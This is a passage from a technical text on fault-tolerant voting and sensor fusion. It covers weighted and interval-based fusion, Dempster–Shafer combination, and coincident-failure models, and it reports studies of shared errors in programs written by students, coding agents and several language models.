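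The weights can be wrong even when nothing has broken, because they depend on estimated accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich consider a designer who estimates each channel's accuracy by counting its right answers in a number of tests. No rule based on such counts is best for every possible set of true accuracies. If the designer simply puts the measured accuracy into the formula, a channel that gets 20 out of 20 tests right has an accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, so the other channels can never overrule it. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count reduces the weight to ln 21, or about 3.0.

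Estimating good weights can take a lot of testing. To guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the weights of three channels are all within 0.5 of their proper values, Berend and Kontorovich's formula requires about 4,900 tests of a channel with an accuracy of 0.9. A channel with an accuracy of 0.99 needs ten times as many, because its errors are rarer. The formula is conservative, and a few hundred tests would probably be enough for the channel with an accuracy of 0.9.

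When there are few tests, one simpler weight for each channel is its measured accuracy minus one half. This rule can't exploit a single excellent channel as fully as the optimal log-odds rule does, but the limit on that channel's weight is partly an advantage if the channel might fail. Five channels with an accuracy of 0.6 can overrule one with an accuracy of 0.99, whereas under log-odds weights it takes twelve.

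A system can also estimate the error rates while it runs. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* counts how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of all the others, using only combined decisions that it classifies as reliable. That should eventually reduce the weight of a broken detector, but it could also reduce the weight of the one detector that is right when the others are wrong together. *Integration of multiple adaptive algorithms for parallel decision fusion* (2016) identifies five methods for estimating the unknown rates, none of which is best under all circumstances, and proposes an algorithm that selects among them.

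Independence is the other weak assumption. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to channels with correlated errors, but the extended rule needs the correlations of every pair, every group of three and so on. For each true answer, three channels have four such correlations and ten channels have 1,013, which is more than most designers could estimate.

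A less demanding precaution is to check whether an answer depends on one channel. In a weighted vote, reversing a channel's vote changes the total by twice its weight. Reversing any single vote therefore leaves the answer unchanged if the total is more than twice the largest weight on the winning side. With weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, even a unanimous vote totals 3.0 and fails this test, so every answer depends on the strong channel. With the five channels above, a unanimous vote totals 5.6 and passes.

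The same idea works for an unweighted sum of three classifiers' scores. One broken classifier can reduce the lead that the other two give the winner over any other class by at most 1. So if every pair of classifiers gives the winner a combined lead of more than 1 over every other class, no single classifier could have changed the answer. The voter can report whether this holds along with its output, which gives a fusion rule some of the protection of masking.

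### Weighting readings by their precision

For numerical readings, the counterpart of the log-odds rule is *inverse-variance weighting*. A sensor's variance is its average squared error, provided that the sensor doesn't read systematically high or low. Suppose two sensors have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂, and the output gives the first a weight of a and the second 1 − a. The variance of the output is then

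a²v₁ + (1 − a)²v₂.

This is smallest when a = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which means that each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the sensor's variance. Elmenreich and Peti apply the formula to any number of sensors. The output has a variance of

1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ),

which is smaller than that of the best sensor.

For example, suppose one thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees and another 0.5. Their variances are then 0.01 and 0.25, so their weights are 100 and 4. If they read 20.0 and 20.6, the output is 20.02, with a typical error of 0.098. The second thermometer hardly affects the output, which is reasonable as long as both work.

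Now take two ordinary thermometers, each with a typical error of 0.5, that read 20.1 and 20.3. A precise thermometer with a listed error of 0.1 is stuck at 35. The output is

(4 × 20.1 + 4 × 20.3 + 100 × 35) / 108 = 33.9.

The formula also gives this output a typical error of 0.096 degrees, although the output is almost 14 degrees off. The stated error depends only on the listed variances, not on how much the sensors disagree. A median would have returned 20.3.

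The problem gets worse if the system estimates each sensor's variance from how much its readings fluctuate. A stuck sensor's readings don't fluctuate, so its estimated variance falls towards zero and its weight grows without limit, until the broken sensor alone determines the fused result. In Elmenreich and Peti's design, each measurement has a four-bit confidence marker with a fixed minimum and maximum, which limits the weight a sensor can get. A sensor that can't test itself gets a standard confidence value based on its expected reliability.

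A designer can test for conflict by squaring the distance between each sensor's reading and the output, dividing by that sensor's variance, and adding up the results. If the listed errors are right, the sum should be about 2 for three sensors. In the example it is over 1,600. This shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault, so the system can withhold the output or switch to a median.

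Elmenreich and Peti also mention a fault-tolerant version of the average, which tolerates at least k faults by first removing the k largest and k smallest values. Because the weights differ, they remove the readings that pull the weighted average furthest in each direction. In the example with k = 1, this removes 35 and 20.1 and leaves 20.3. The method discards two readings for every fault it has to tolerate, even when all the sensors are healthy. With three sensors, only one reading is left and most of the benefit of fusion is lost.

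### Intervals that mask and fuse at once

Marzullo's method masks faults and improves precision in the same calculation. As in Parhami's interval vote, each sensor supplies an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. The designer assumes that at most f of the n sensors are faulty, so the true value must be in at least n − f of the intervals. The output runs from the lowest point that lies in at least n − f intervals to the highest such point. A program can find it by sorting the endpoints and going through them in order, counting how many intervals contain the current point.

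In this example, at most one of four thermometers is faulty. A reports 19.8 to 20.4, B reports 20.0 to 20.6 and C reports 20.2 to 21.0. The output interval must start and end at points that lie in three of the four intervals. The table shows the result for different intervals from the fourth thermometer, D.

| Interval from D | Points in at least three intervals | Marzullo's output | Brooks–Iyengar estimate |
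|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 to 35.1 | 20.2 to 20.4 | 20.2 to 20.4 | 20.30 |
| 20.3 to 21.5 | 20.2 to 20.6 | 20.2 to 20.6 | 20.37 |
| 20.5 to 21.5 | 20.2 to 20.4 and 20.5 to 20.6 | 20.2 to 20.6 | 20.43 |
| 0 to 100 | 20.0 to 20.6 | 20.0 to 20.6 | 20.30 |

The sensor stuck at 35, which dominated the inverse-variance average, has no influence here. Its narrow interval gives it no extra weight, and because that interval doesn't overlap the output, the system can also conclude that the sensor is faulty. The other three thermometers narrow the temperature down to 0.2 degrees, although none of their own intervals is narrower than 0.6. A slightly wrong sensor does more harm than a wildly wrong one. If the true temperature is 20.25, the interval from 20.3 to 21.5 is wrong but still overlaps the others, so the system can't reject it. The output then doubles in width, though it still contains the true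 temperature.

The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm uses the same overlaps to produce a single estimate. It averages the midpoints of all stretches that lie in at least n − f intervals, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that cover its stretch. In the second row, three intervals cover 20.2 to 20.3, four cover 20.3 to 20.4, and three cover 20.4 to 20.6. The estimate is (3 × 20.25 + 4 × 20.35 + 3 × 20.5)/10, or about 20.37.

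In the third row, only B and C cover the stretch between 20.4 and 20.5, so the true temperature can't be there if at most one thermometer is faulty. Marzullo's method fills such gaps so that the control program always receives a single interval. The Brooks–Iyengar estimate of 20.43 is inside the gap, so it is a compromise between two possible ranges and can't be exactly right. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (2015) compares the two methods' worst-case precision.

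Both outputs can also jump when an interval shifts slightly. If D's interval starts at 20.60, it just touches B's, and Marzullo's output ends at 20.6. If D's starts at 20.61, the output ends at 20.4. A control program that reacts strongly to small changes would need protection from these jumps.

How many sensors a system needs depends on how they fail. With three sensors and one fault, the output interval always contains the true value, but if the faulty sensor reports a far too wide interval, the output can be wider than either healthy sensor's interval. Marzullo proves that four sensors prevent this. If every sensor reports a single point instead of an interval and the faulty ones are a minority, his method gives the same result as a majority voter.

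The answers to the three questions are therefore mixed for this method. It needs all the sensors to report the same quantity, at least after conversion, and it can return a range that no sensor reported. Its error model needs only a limit on each sensor's error and on the number of faults, whereas inverse-variance weighting needs the size of the typical error. The guarantee no longer holds if a healthy sensor exceeds its error limit or more sensors fail than the designer assumed.

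The designer must also decide what the system should do when a threshold is inside the interval. Marzullo uses a chemical vessel as an example. The relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is too high, because an unnecessary opening is better than an explosion. But the system should inject a catalyst only if every pressure in the interval is above the required minimum.

Parhami warns against applying the method to ranges with a different meaning. Several programs may each propose a range in which any setting would be acceptable, and the ranges from healthy programs can then fail to overlap at all. According to Parhami, a bare majority is never safe in that case, and tolerating f faulty programs takes at least 3f + 1 programs in total, with a higher threshold for agreement.

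### Dempster–Shafer combination

*Dempster–Shafer theory* extends this kind of reasoning to classes. An ordinary classifier assigns belief only to single classes, but a Dempster–Shafer source can also assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. For example, a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, may detect something the size of a person but be unable to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. It can assign 0.8 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.2 to "anything".

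Dempster's rule combines two sources in three steps:

1. Multiply every belief of the first source by every belief of the second.
2. Give each product to the classes that the two sets have in common.
3. Discard the products of sets with nothing in common, which are the *conflict*, and scale up the rest until they add up to 1.

Suppose a camera assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "cyclist", 0.2 to "car" and 0.1 to "anything". The lidar can't recognise a pedestrian, but combining its output with the camera's raises "pedestrian" to 0.71 and reduces "car" to 0.05. The rest goes to "cyclist" and to the two sets.

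The last step of the rule caused a long dispute. In a famous counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, two doctors examine a patient. Each assigns 0.01 to a brain tumour, but one assigns the remaining 0.99 to meningitis and the other assigns it to concussion. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the tumour up to 1, which means complete certainty in a diagnosis that both doctors considered very unlikely.

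If each doctor really can rule out the other's diagnosis, a tumour is the only possibility left and the result is correct. The problem is treating a belief of zero as meaning that a diagnosis is impossible. When every source assigns belief only to single classes, Dempster's rule is the same as the product rule, so this is the most extreme form of the veto in the second product-rule example.

*Discounting* is the usual remedy. A designer who trusts the doctors only 90 percent multiplies each doctor's beliefs by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "anything". The combined result is about 0.47 each for meningitis and concussion, 0.01 for the tumour and 0.05 for "anything", which describes the disagreement well. Viswanathan and Varshney report that researchers have used discounting for detectors that may be jammed or defective. The voter can also withhold its answer when the conflict, which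 it would otherwise discard, is large.

The right discount depends on how reliable each source is. Masakuna and colleagues observe that Dempster–Shafer and Bayesian methods both rely on the classifiers' past performance, so neither suits a voter without that record. They see rules that treat all classifiers equally, such as the sum or the majority, as the natural starting point for such a voter.

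### Trained combiners

A designer can learn an error model from examples instead of choosing one. A *trained combiner* is a rule whose parameters come from the channels' past outputs and the correct answers. Rao's *Distributed Decision Fusion Using Empirical Estimation* studies this approach for detection systems with training examples but unknown error rates.

The simplest kind is a table called a *behaviour-knowledge space*. It has one cell for each combination of labels the channels can produce, and each cell stores how often each class was correct in the examples with that combination. If one digit reader outputs 3 and another outputs 5, and the digit was usually an 8 in those examples, the table returns 8. The table doesn't assume independent errors, because it records the combinations as they occurred.

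The table fills slowly, however. Three networks that distinguish 43 traffic signs have 43³, or 79,507, combinations of outputs, but the traffic-sign experiment used only 6,315 pictures to set its weights. Doran and Reif's first pair of digit readers has only 100 cells, but 90 are for disagreements, and the pair disagreed on just 46 of 10,000 images. The table would therefore have the least data on disagreements, where it would be most useful to the voter.

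*Stacking* avoids empty cells by training another model, such as a logistic regression, on the channels' labels or scores. This model can generalise from similar combinations and learn that one network is better on certain signs and another on the rest. It must be trained on examples the channels haven't seen. Otherwise, a network that has memorised its training pictures looks almost perfect and gets far too much weight.

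Some trained combiners select a channel instead of mixing outputs. *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) describes tests with a small radio-controlled car. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, and the system then used a steering network specialised for that part of the track. In initial offline tests, this performed significantly better than a single network. But the selecting network sometimes chose the wrong specialist, and in this design no other channel could correct the mistake.

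All of these combiners can go wrong when the data change. Suppose a combiner learned in clear weather that the camera is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with another sensor. In heavy snow the camera may be right in only 10 of 100, but the combiner will keep choosing it. The effect is the same as when the strong channel fails in the log-odds example, though here the camera isn't broken. A majority vote also gets worse in snow if most of its channels do, but it doesn't add errors by relying on an outdated ranking.

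A behaviour-knowledge space can detect some of these changes, because unfamiliar conditions often produce unfamiliar combinations of labels, and an empty cell is a reason to withhold the answer. A stacked model returns an answer for any combination, so it needs a separate monitor. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe two suitable kinds. One compares the most recent predictions with a longer history to detect a shift in which classes occur. The other records the patterns of active neurons seen on the training data and rejects an answer if the current pattern isn't among them.

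Updates to the channels have a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that retraining a network can introduce new errors even when it improves average performance. A combiner trained on the old network's errors then models the new network incorrectly, so its designers should retrain and retest it whenever a channel changes.

### A camera and a lidar

Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a test vehicle, a converted golf cart meant to serve as a taxi on private property. It measured the distance to other vehicles with both a stereo camera and a lidar, while neural networks detected the vehicles in the image. The distance measurement should return a plausible value when the networks detect an object and no value when they detect nothing. The system can check this consistency even though object detection and distance measurement are different tasks.

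But it can't outvote either distance channel when the two disagree, because neither has a majority. The designers had to add a third channel or trust one of the two more, and they chose to trust the lidar as long as the networks detected a vehicle, with the stereo camera's distance as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues say this arrangement would suffer only if the camera was sometimes right when the lidar was wrong. But it would also suffer if both were wrong by similar amounts, because the check would then pass.

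Even the check needs a small error model. A stereo camera's distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an error of 0.2 metres at 10 metres becomes 1.8 metres at 30. If the lidar reads 30.0 metres and the camera 32.5, the camera's error explains the difference. The same 2.5-metre difference at 10 metres would indicate a fault. Inverse-variance weighting would give almost exactly the lidar's reading in both cases.

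For a label such as "pedestrian", the designer can make the two channels comparable by reducing each output to a yes or no on whether a pedestrian is ahead. Cheng and colleagues list the two simplest ways to combine these outputs, OR (one out of two) and AND (two out of two). Chair and Varshney's rule gives the conditions under which each is right.

Suppose the camera misses 2 percent of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other cases, while the lidar misses 3 percent and gives a false alarm in 2 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that one case in a hundred has a pedestrian, so the odds of a pedestrian start at 1 to 99. If only the camera reports a pedestrian, the two votes multiply the odds by (0.98 × 0.03)/(0.01 × 0.98) = 3, which gives 1 to 33. If only the lidar reports one, the factor is (0.02 × 0.97)/(0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98, which gives about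 1 to 101.

The best rule therefore depends on how many times worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to brake for nothing:

- **Up to 33 times.** The car should brake only if both channels report a pedestrian, which is AND.
- **Between 33 and 101 times.** It should follow the camera.
- **More than 101 times.** It should brake if either channel reports a pedestrian, which is OR.

Instead of both channels reporting to a separate voter, the first can pass its decision to the second, which combines it with its own measurement. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that with two detectors, such a chain can always do at least as well as a separate voter. For example, the lidar program could take the camera's answer as an extra input and accept a weaker signal when the camera has reported a pedestrian. However, the channels are then no longer independent, and a broken link reduces performance considerably.

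The three rules also respond differently when a sensor fails. If mud covers the lidar and it never reports anything, the AND rule never brakes, while OR and the camera-following rule still detect 98 percent of pedestrians. If the camera stops detecting anything instead, the camera-following rule misses every pedestrian, although the lidar still detects 97 percent of them. Only OR keeps working after either failure, but even when both sensors work, it brakes in about 3 percent of the cases without a pedestrian.

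## Errors that classifiers share

Every voter described so far relies on the channels failing on different cases. A *shared error* is a case on which several channels fail. If three digit readers all return 8 for the letter B, then majority, plurality and positively weighted votes also return 8, and an agreement-based voter accepts it.

A voter that picks one of the channels' answers can be right only when at least one channel is right, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of such cases. Doran and Reif's first pair of digit readers both misread the same 24 of the 10,000 images, so a voter choosing between their answers can be at most 99.76 percent accurate. A majority vote among three channels usually falls short of its limit, because two channels that make the same mistake outvote a third that is right.

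A rule that can return a class no classifier chose isn't bound by this ceiling, but it rarely does better. Adding scores doesn't help when all the classifiers put the same wrong class first, since that class has the highest total. A behaviour-knowledge space can overrule a unanimous vote, but only if that label was usually wrong when the classifiers agreed on it in the training examples. A designer who knew of such a case would probably do better to retrain the classifiers.

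### When the faulty channels agree

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the French accident investigators, water had entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier, and it froze in flight. The two sensors stuck at nearly the same angle, so the flight computers rejected the third, the only one still working. The crew then slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the automatic stall protection, which did not work because it relied on the stuck sensors.

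Two sensors that fail independently would rarely get stuck at the same angle. These two froze during cruise, when both showed the same correct value, so they still agreed after the real angle changed. The vote followed its rule, which took agreement between sensors as a sign that they were working.

Software can fail in the same way. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the landing of China Airlines flight CI202 in Taipei in June 2020. All three primary flight control computers of the Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it with the manual brakes about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been through more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case.

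### Why separate development doesn't make failures independent

Designers use diversity to avoid shared failures, but programs tend to fail on the same inputs even when separate teams write them without talking to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using a model with very few assumptions.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for one task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it. A difficult input has a high θ and an easy one has a θ near zero. The model works just as well for classifiers if θ(x) is the share of networks that misread image x, out of all the networks a team might have trained. The chance that two versions fail together follows in three steps:

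1. Pick one version at random. It fails on input x with probability θ(x), so on a random input it fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs the system meets in use.
2. Pick a second version separately. On any given input the two failures are independent, so both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². On a random input, both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

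P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If the first version fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail too.

A majority vote of three classifiers fails with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³]. This expression applies the formula for triple-modular redundancy, written in terms of error probability, to each input and averages the results.

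Suppose 1 percent of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0. A single version fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.25 percent, a hundred times the 0.0025 percent expected if they failed independently. On the inputs with θ = 0.5, a majority of three fails with probability 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so overall it fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, the same as a single version. The table compares this case with four others in which a single version is equally reliable.

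| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | One version | Two together | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.56% | 0.59% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Voting helps on inputs that fewer than half of all versions get wrong and makes things worse on inputs that more than half get wrong. More versions strengthen both effects. If a task has both kinds of input, adding versions can first reduce the number of failures and then increase it.

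Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they could only study how different assumptions about it change the result. They assumed the system had no safe state, so they counted every joint failure as a system failure, even if the two versions gave different wrong outputs. A system that can withhold its answer does better than their formula suggests, because two different wrong labels lead to an undecided result instead of an accepted error.

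### Forcing the channels to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the versions come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allowed versions to come from different development methods. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software*, the first model describes teams that are free to work as they like, while the second describes *forced diversity*, in which a higher authority makes the teams work differently.

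Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that versions built with methods A and B fail on input x. Both fail on x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so forced diversity can do better than independence. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends this result to hardware that works in changing environments.

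For example, suppose versions from method A fail half the time on 1 percent of inputs, and versions from method B fail half the time on a different 1 percent. A version from A and a version from B never fail on the same input. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs. A vote of two versions from A and one from B fails only when both A versions fail, which happens on 0.25 percent of inputs, half the rate for three versions from A.

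The probability that a version from A and a version from B fail together is at most the average of the probabilities for two versions from A and two versions from B. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_Aθ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. But if A is much better than B, two versions from A can still be the best choice.

The covariance depends on what makes a case difficult. Darkness makes it hard for a camera to detect pedestrians but barely affects a lidar, which supplies its own light. A blurred picture is hard for networks of any design. Classifiers that use different sensors are therefore more likely to have a low covariance than different networks that share a camera.

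### How much a majority can gain or lose

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, calculated how much shared errors can change the accuracy of a majority vote. In their example, three classifiers each label the same ten objects and get exactly six right. A majority vote would be right 64.8 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but its accuracy can range from 40 to 90 percent depending on how the errors overlap.

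These limits follow from counting right answers. The three classifiers give 18 in total on the ten objects. The majority is right on an object only if at least two classifiers are, so it can be right on at most nine objects. Each object the majority gets right has at most three right answers, and each object it gets wrong has at most one. If the majority is right on w objects, 3w + (10 − w) must therefore be at least 18, so w is at least 4. In general, if each of three classifiers has accuracy p, and p is at least one third, the majority's accuracy lies between (3p − 1)/2 and the smaller of 3p/2 and 1. With p = 0.9, it is between 85 and 100 percent.

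| Case | Objects that all three read | Objects that two read | Objects that one reads | Objects that none reads | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Intermediate | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Worst | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

Designers often measure diversity by comparing classifiers two at a time, but this can be misleading, as the last two rows show. In both rows, every pair of classifiers is right together on four objects, wrong together on two and split on the other four. Any pairwise measure therefore has the same value for both rows, yet the majority vote is right twice as often in one as in the other.

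Two wrong answers are enough to lose a majority vote among three classifiers. If all three misread an object, the third wrong answer changes nothing, whereas on another object it could have helped lose the vote. For a fixed total number of wrong answers, the vote is therefore least accurate when exactly two classifiers share each error, more accurate when all three share it, and most accurate when each error occurs alone.

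Of the 28 possible arrangements, 12 beat independent classifiers, 11 are exactly as accurate as a single classifier and 5 are worse. Kuncheva and colleagues point out that nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice, so these counts aren't probabilities. In a later article, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) found that the largest improvement requires every pair of classifiers to have the same negative dependence, meaning that they tend to err on different objects. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real problems. The upper limit of 90 percent is therefore mostly of theoretical interest.

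### Programs written by students and by coding agents

Researchers can study shared errors more easily in ordinary programs than in image classifiers, because a reference program can check millions of outputs automatically. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal without communicating with each other. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

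*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with AI systems that write and correct code. The experimenters combined five such systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program from the original specification. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference program's.

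At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Writing the programs in different languages didn't prevent these shared failures. Each of the three language groups had 419 inputs on which at least two of its programs failed, compared with between 3 and 24 expected under independence.

Across all 17,296 possible triples of programs, voting reduced mean failures from 387.44 to 130.99. If the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the mean for a vote would have been about 0.45. Still, 11,844 of the triples never failed.

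The published counts fit a pattern in which eighteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two others share 10 failures, and every other failure occurs in only one program. Of the possible sets of three programs, 5,406 include at least two of the eighteen, and 46 include the other pair. The total, 5,452, is exactly the number of sets that failed at least once. A vote among three programs therefore nearly always fails on either all 419 inputs or none.

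Most of the improvement came from removing errors that only one program made. Of the 387 failures per program, about 230 were of this kind, and voting removed them all. The other 157 or so came from the 419 shared inputs, and voting reduced these only to 131. One very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the 230. Without it, a single program would have failed only about 173 times on average, so voting would have helped far less.

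Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. If the permitted radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Programs from different models and in different languages made this same mistake. An earlier study of the students' programs had also traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

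Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a program compares numbers within a tolerance. These failures are more debatable than others because the experimenters regard the specification as ambiguous on this point. Brilliant and colleagues found a similar problem in human-written programs, where correct versions disagree near a threshold.

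The experiment doesn't quite show that voting is the best use of the 48 programs. Twenty-seven of them never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex. A team with a reliable reference program could test the candidates and use one of the 27. Voting is more useful when a team can't test the programs this thoroughly, but then it also can't tell whether the three it chose share an error. The experiment also covered only one task and one program from each configuration.

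### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts for each combination. They discarded the 40.8 percent of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and, on average, about twenty tests of extreme inputs.

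For each pair of programs, the researchers calculated a score by subtracting the number of shared failures expected by chance from the actual number and dividing the difference by its standard deviation. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. If they fail the same three, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

The average score was 2.04 on the ordinary tests, and 65.9 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. The average rose to 3.39 on the extreme inputs. Programs from the same model shared more failures than those from different models, but different models were still far from independent. The least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while one pair of weaker models scored 2.40.

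The calculation assumes that all tests in a group are equally difficult, so a few hard tests that most programs fail would raise the score. Nogueira and colleagues treat this as a limitation, but it hardly matters for voting, because variation in difficulty causes the shared failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

They also measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieves. Their *redundancy effectiveness* is

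(R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_vote is the share of problems that a majority vote solves completely, R_single is the average share that its members solve alone, and R_independent is the share that the vote would solve if its members failed independently. A value of 1 means that voting improved on the average member by as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means that it gave no improvement.

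Voting among three programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43. With five programs, reliability was 0.91 and effectiveness 0.44. The next table shows how these values depend on what the programs in a vote have in common. "Different" means at least two of the programs differ.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
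| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models clearly helps most. Changing the prompt has little effect, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair of models reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, but voting among five programs made one pair of weak models less reliable.

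The quality of the models mattered more than their diversity. No combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98, and the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. Five programs from the same model were more reliable on average than five from different models, 0.94 compared with 0.91, because the strong models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the same-model groups.

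The absolute figures call for some caution. Only 40.2 percent of all programs passed every test. That is 68 percent of those that survived the basic tests, compared with a published reliability of 88 percent. The published figure is an average over problems rather than programs, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also left out the largest current models, which may do better, since the stronger models they tested had failures that overlapped less with those of other models.

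They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. A voter can still mask some of the failures if such programs fail on different inputs. But their apparent diversity may depend on the chosen tests, and the common fault could make them all fail together on other inputs.

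### How far can designers rely on diversity?

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that diversity among learned components can support a strong safety claim. They accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems with only one, but argue that it is hard to show whether diversity helps in a particular system, or by how much.

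In one example, two systems each fail in at most one case in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities suggests that both fail together in one case in 100 million. But if one input in 5,000 has θ = 0.5, each system still fails in one case in 10,000, while both fail together in one case in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as often as the multiplication suggests.

Testing can't easily settle which figure is right. To show with 95 percent confidence that two systems fail together in fewer than one case in 100 million, a team would need about 300 million representative cases without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby say that tests can reveal that failures aren't independent and can justify modest confidence that they are, but can't validate independence to the level a critical system requires. They also say that hard cases don't seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them. For example,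 they doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, as happened with one of Cruise's cars.

Madahar and Ashmore (2019) are more optimistic in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*. They argue that machine learning makes diverse versions cheaper to produce, and they expect diversity to be more useful where engineers can't specify the required behaviour precisely. The coding-agent experiment supports the point about cost, since 69 attempts produced 48 working programs. But the circle mistake shows that cheap versions can be much less diverse than their labels suggest.

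Human programmers may differ from language models in this respect. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Using different languages made the programs more diverse. For example, C programmers were more likely than Pascal programmers to get a certain kind of loop wrong. The benefit of combining versions fell as the individual versions became more reliable. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's model if better programmers mostly eliminate the easy errors, leaving failures concentrated on hard inputs.

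The measured gains are consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby, because an average improvement is a much weaker claim than a guaranteed failure rate. Voting made the average triple of agent-written programs better than the average single program, but almost a third of the triples still failed on the same 419 inputs. An engineer approving a particular triple needs to know whether it is in that third.

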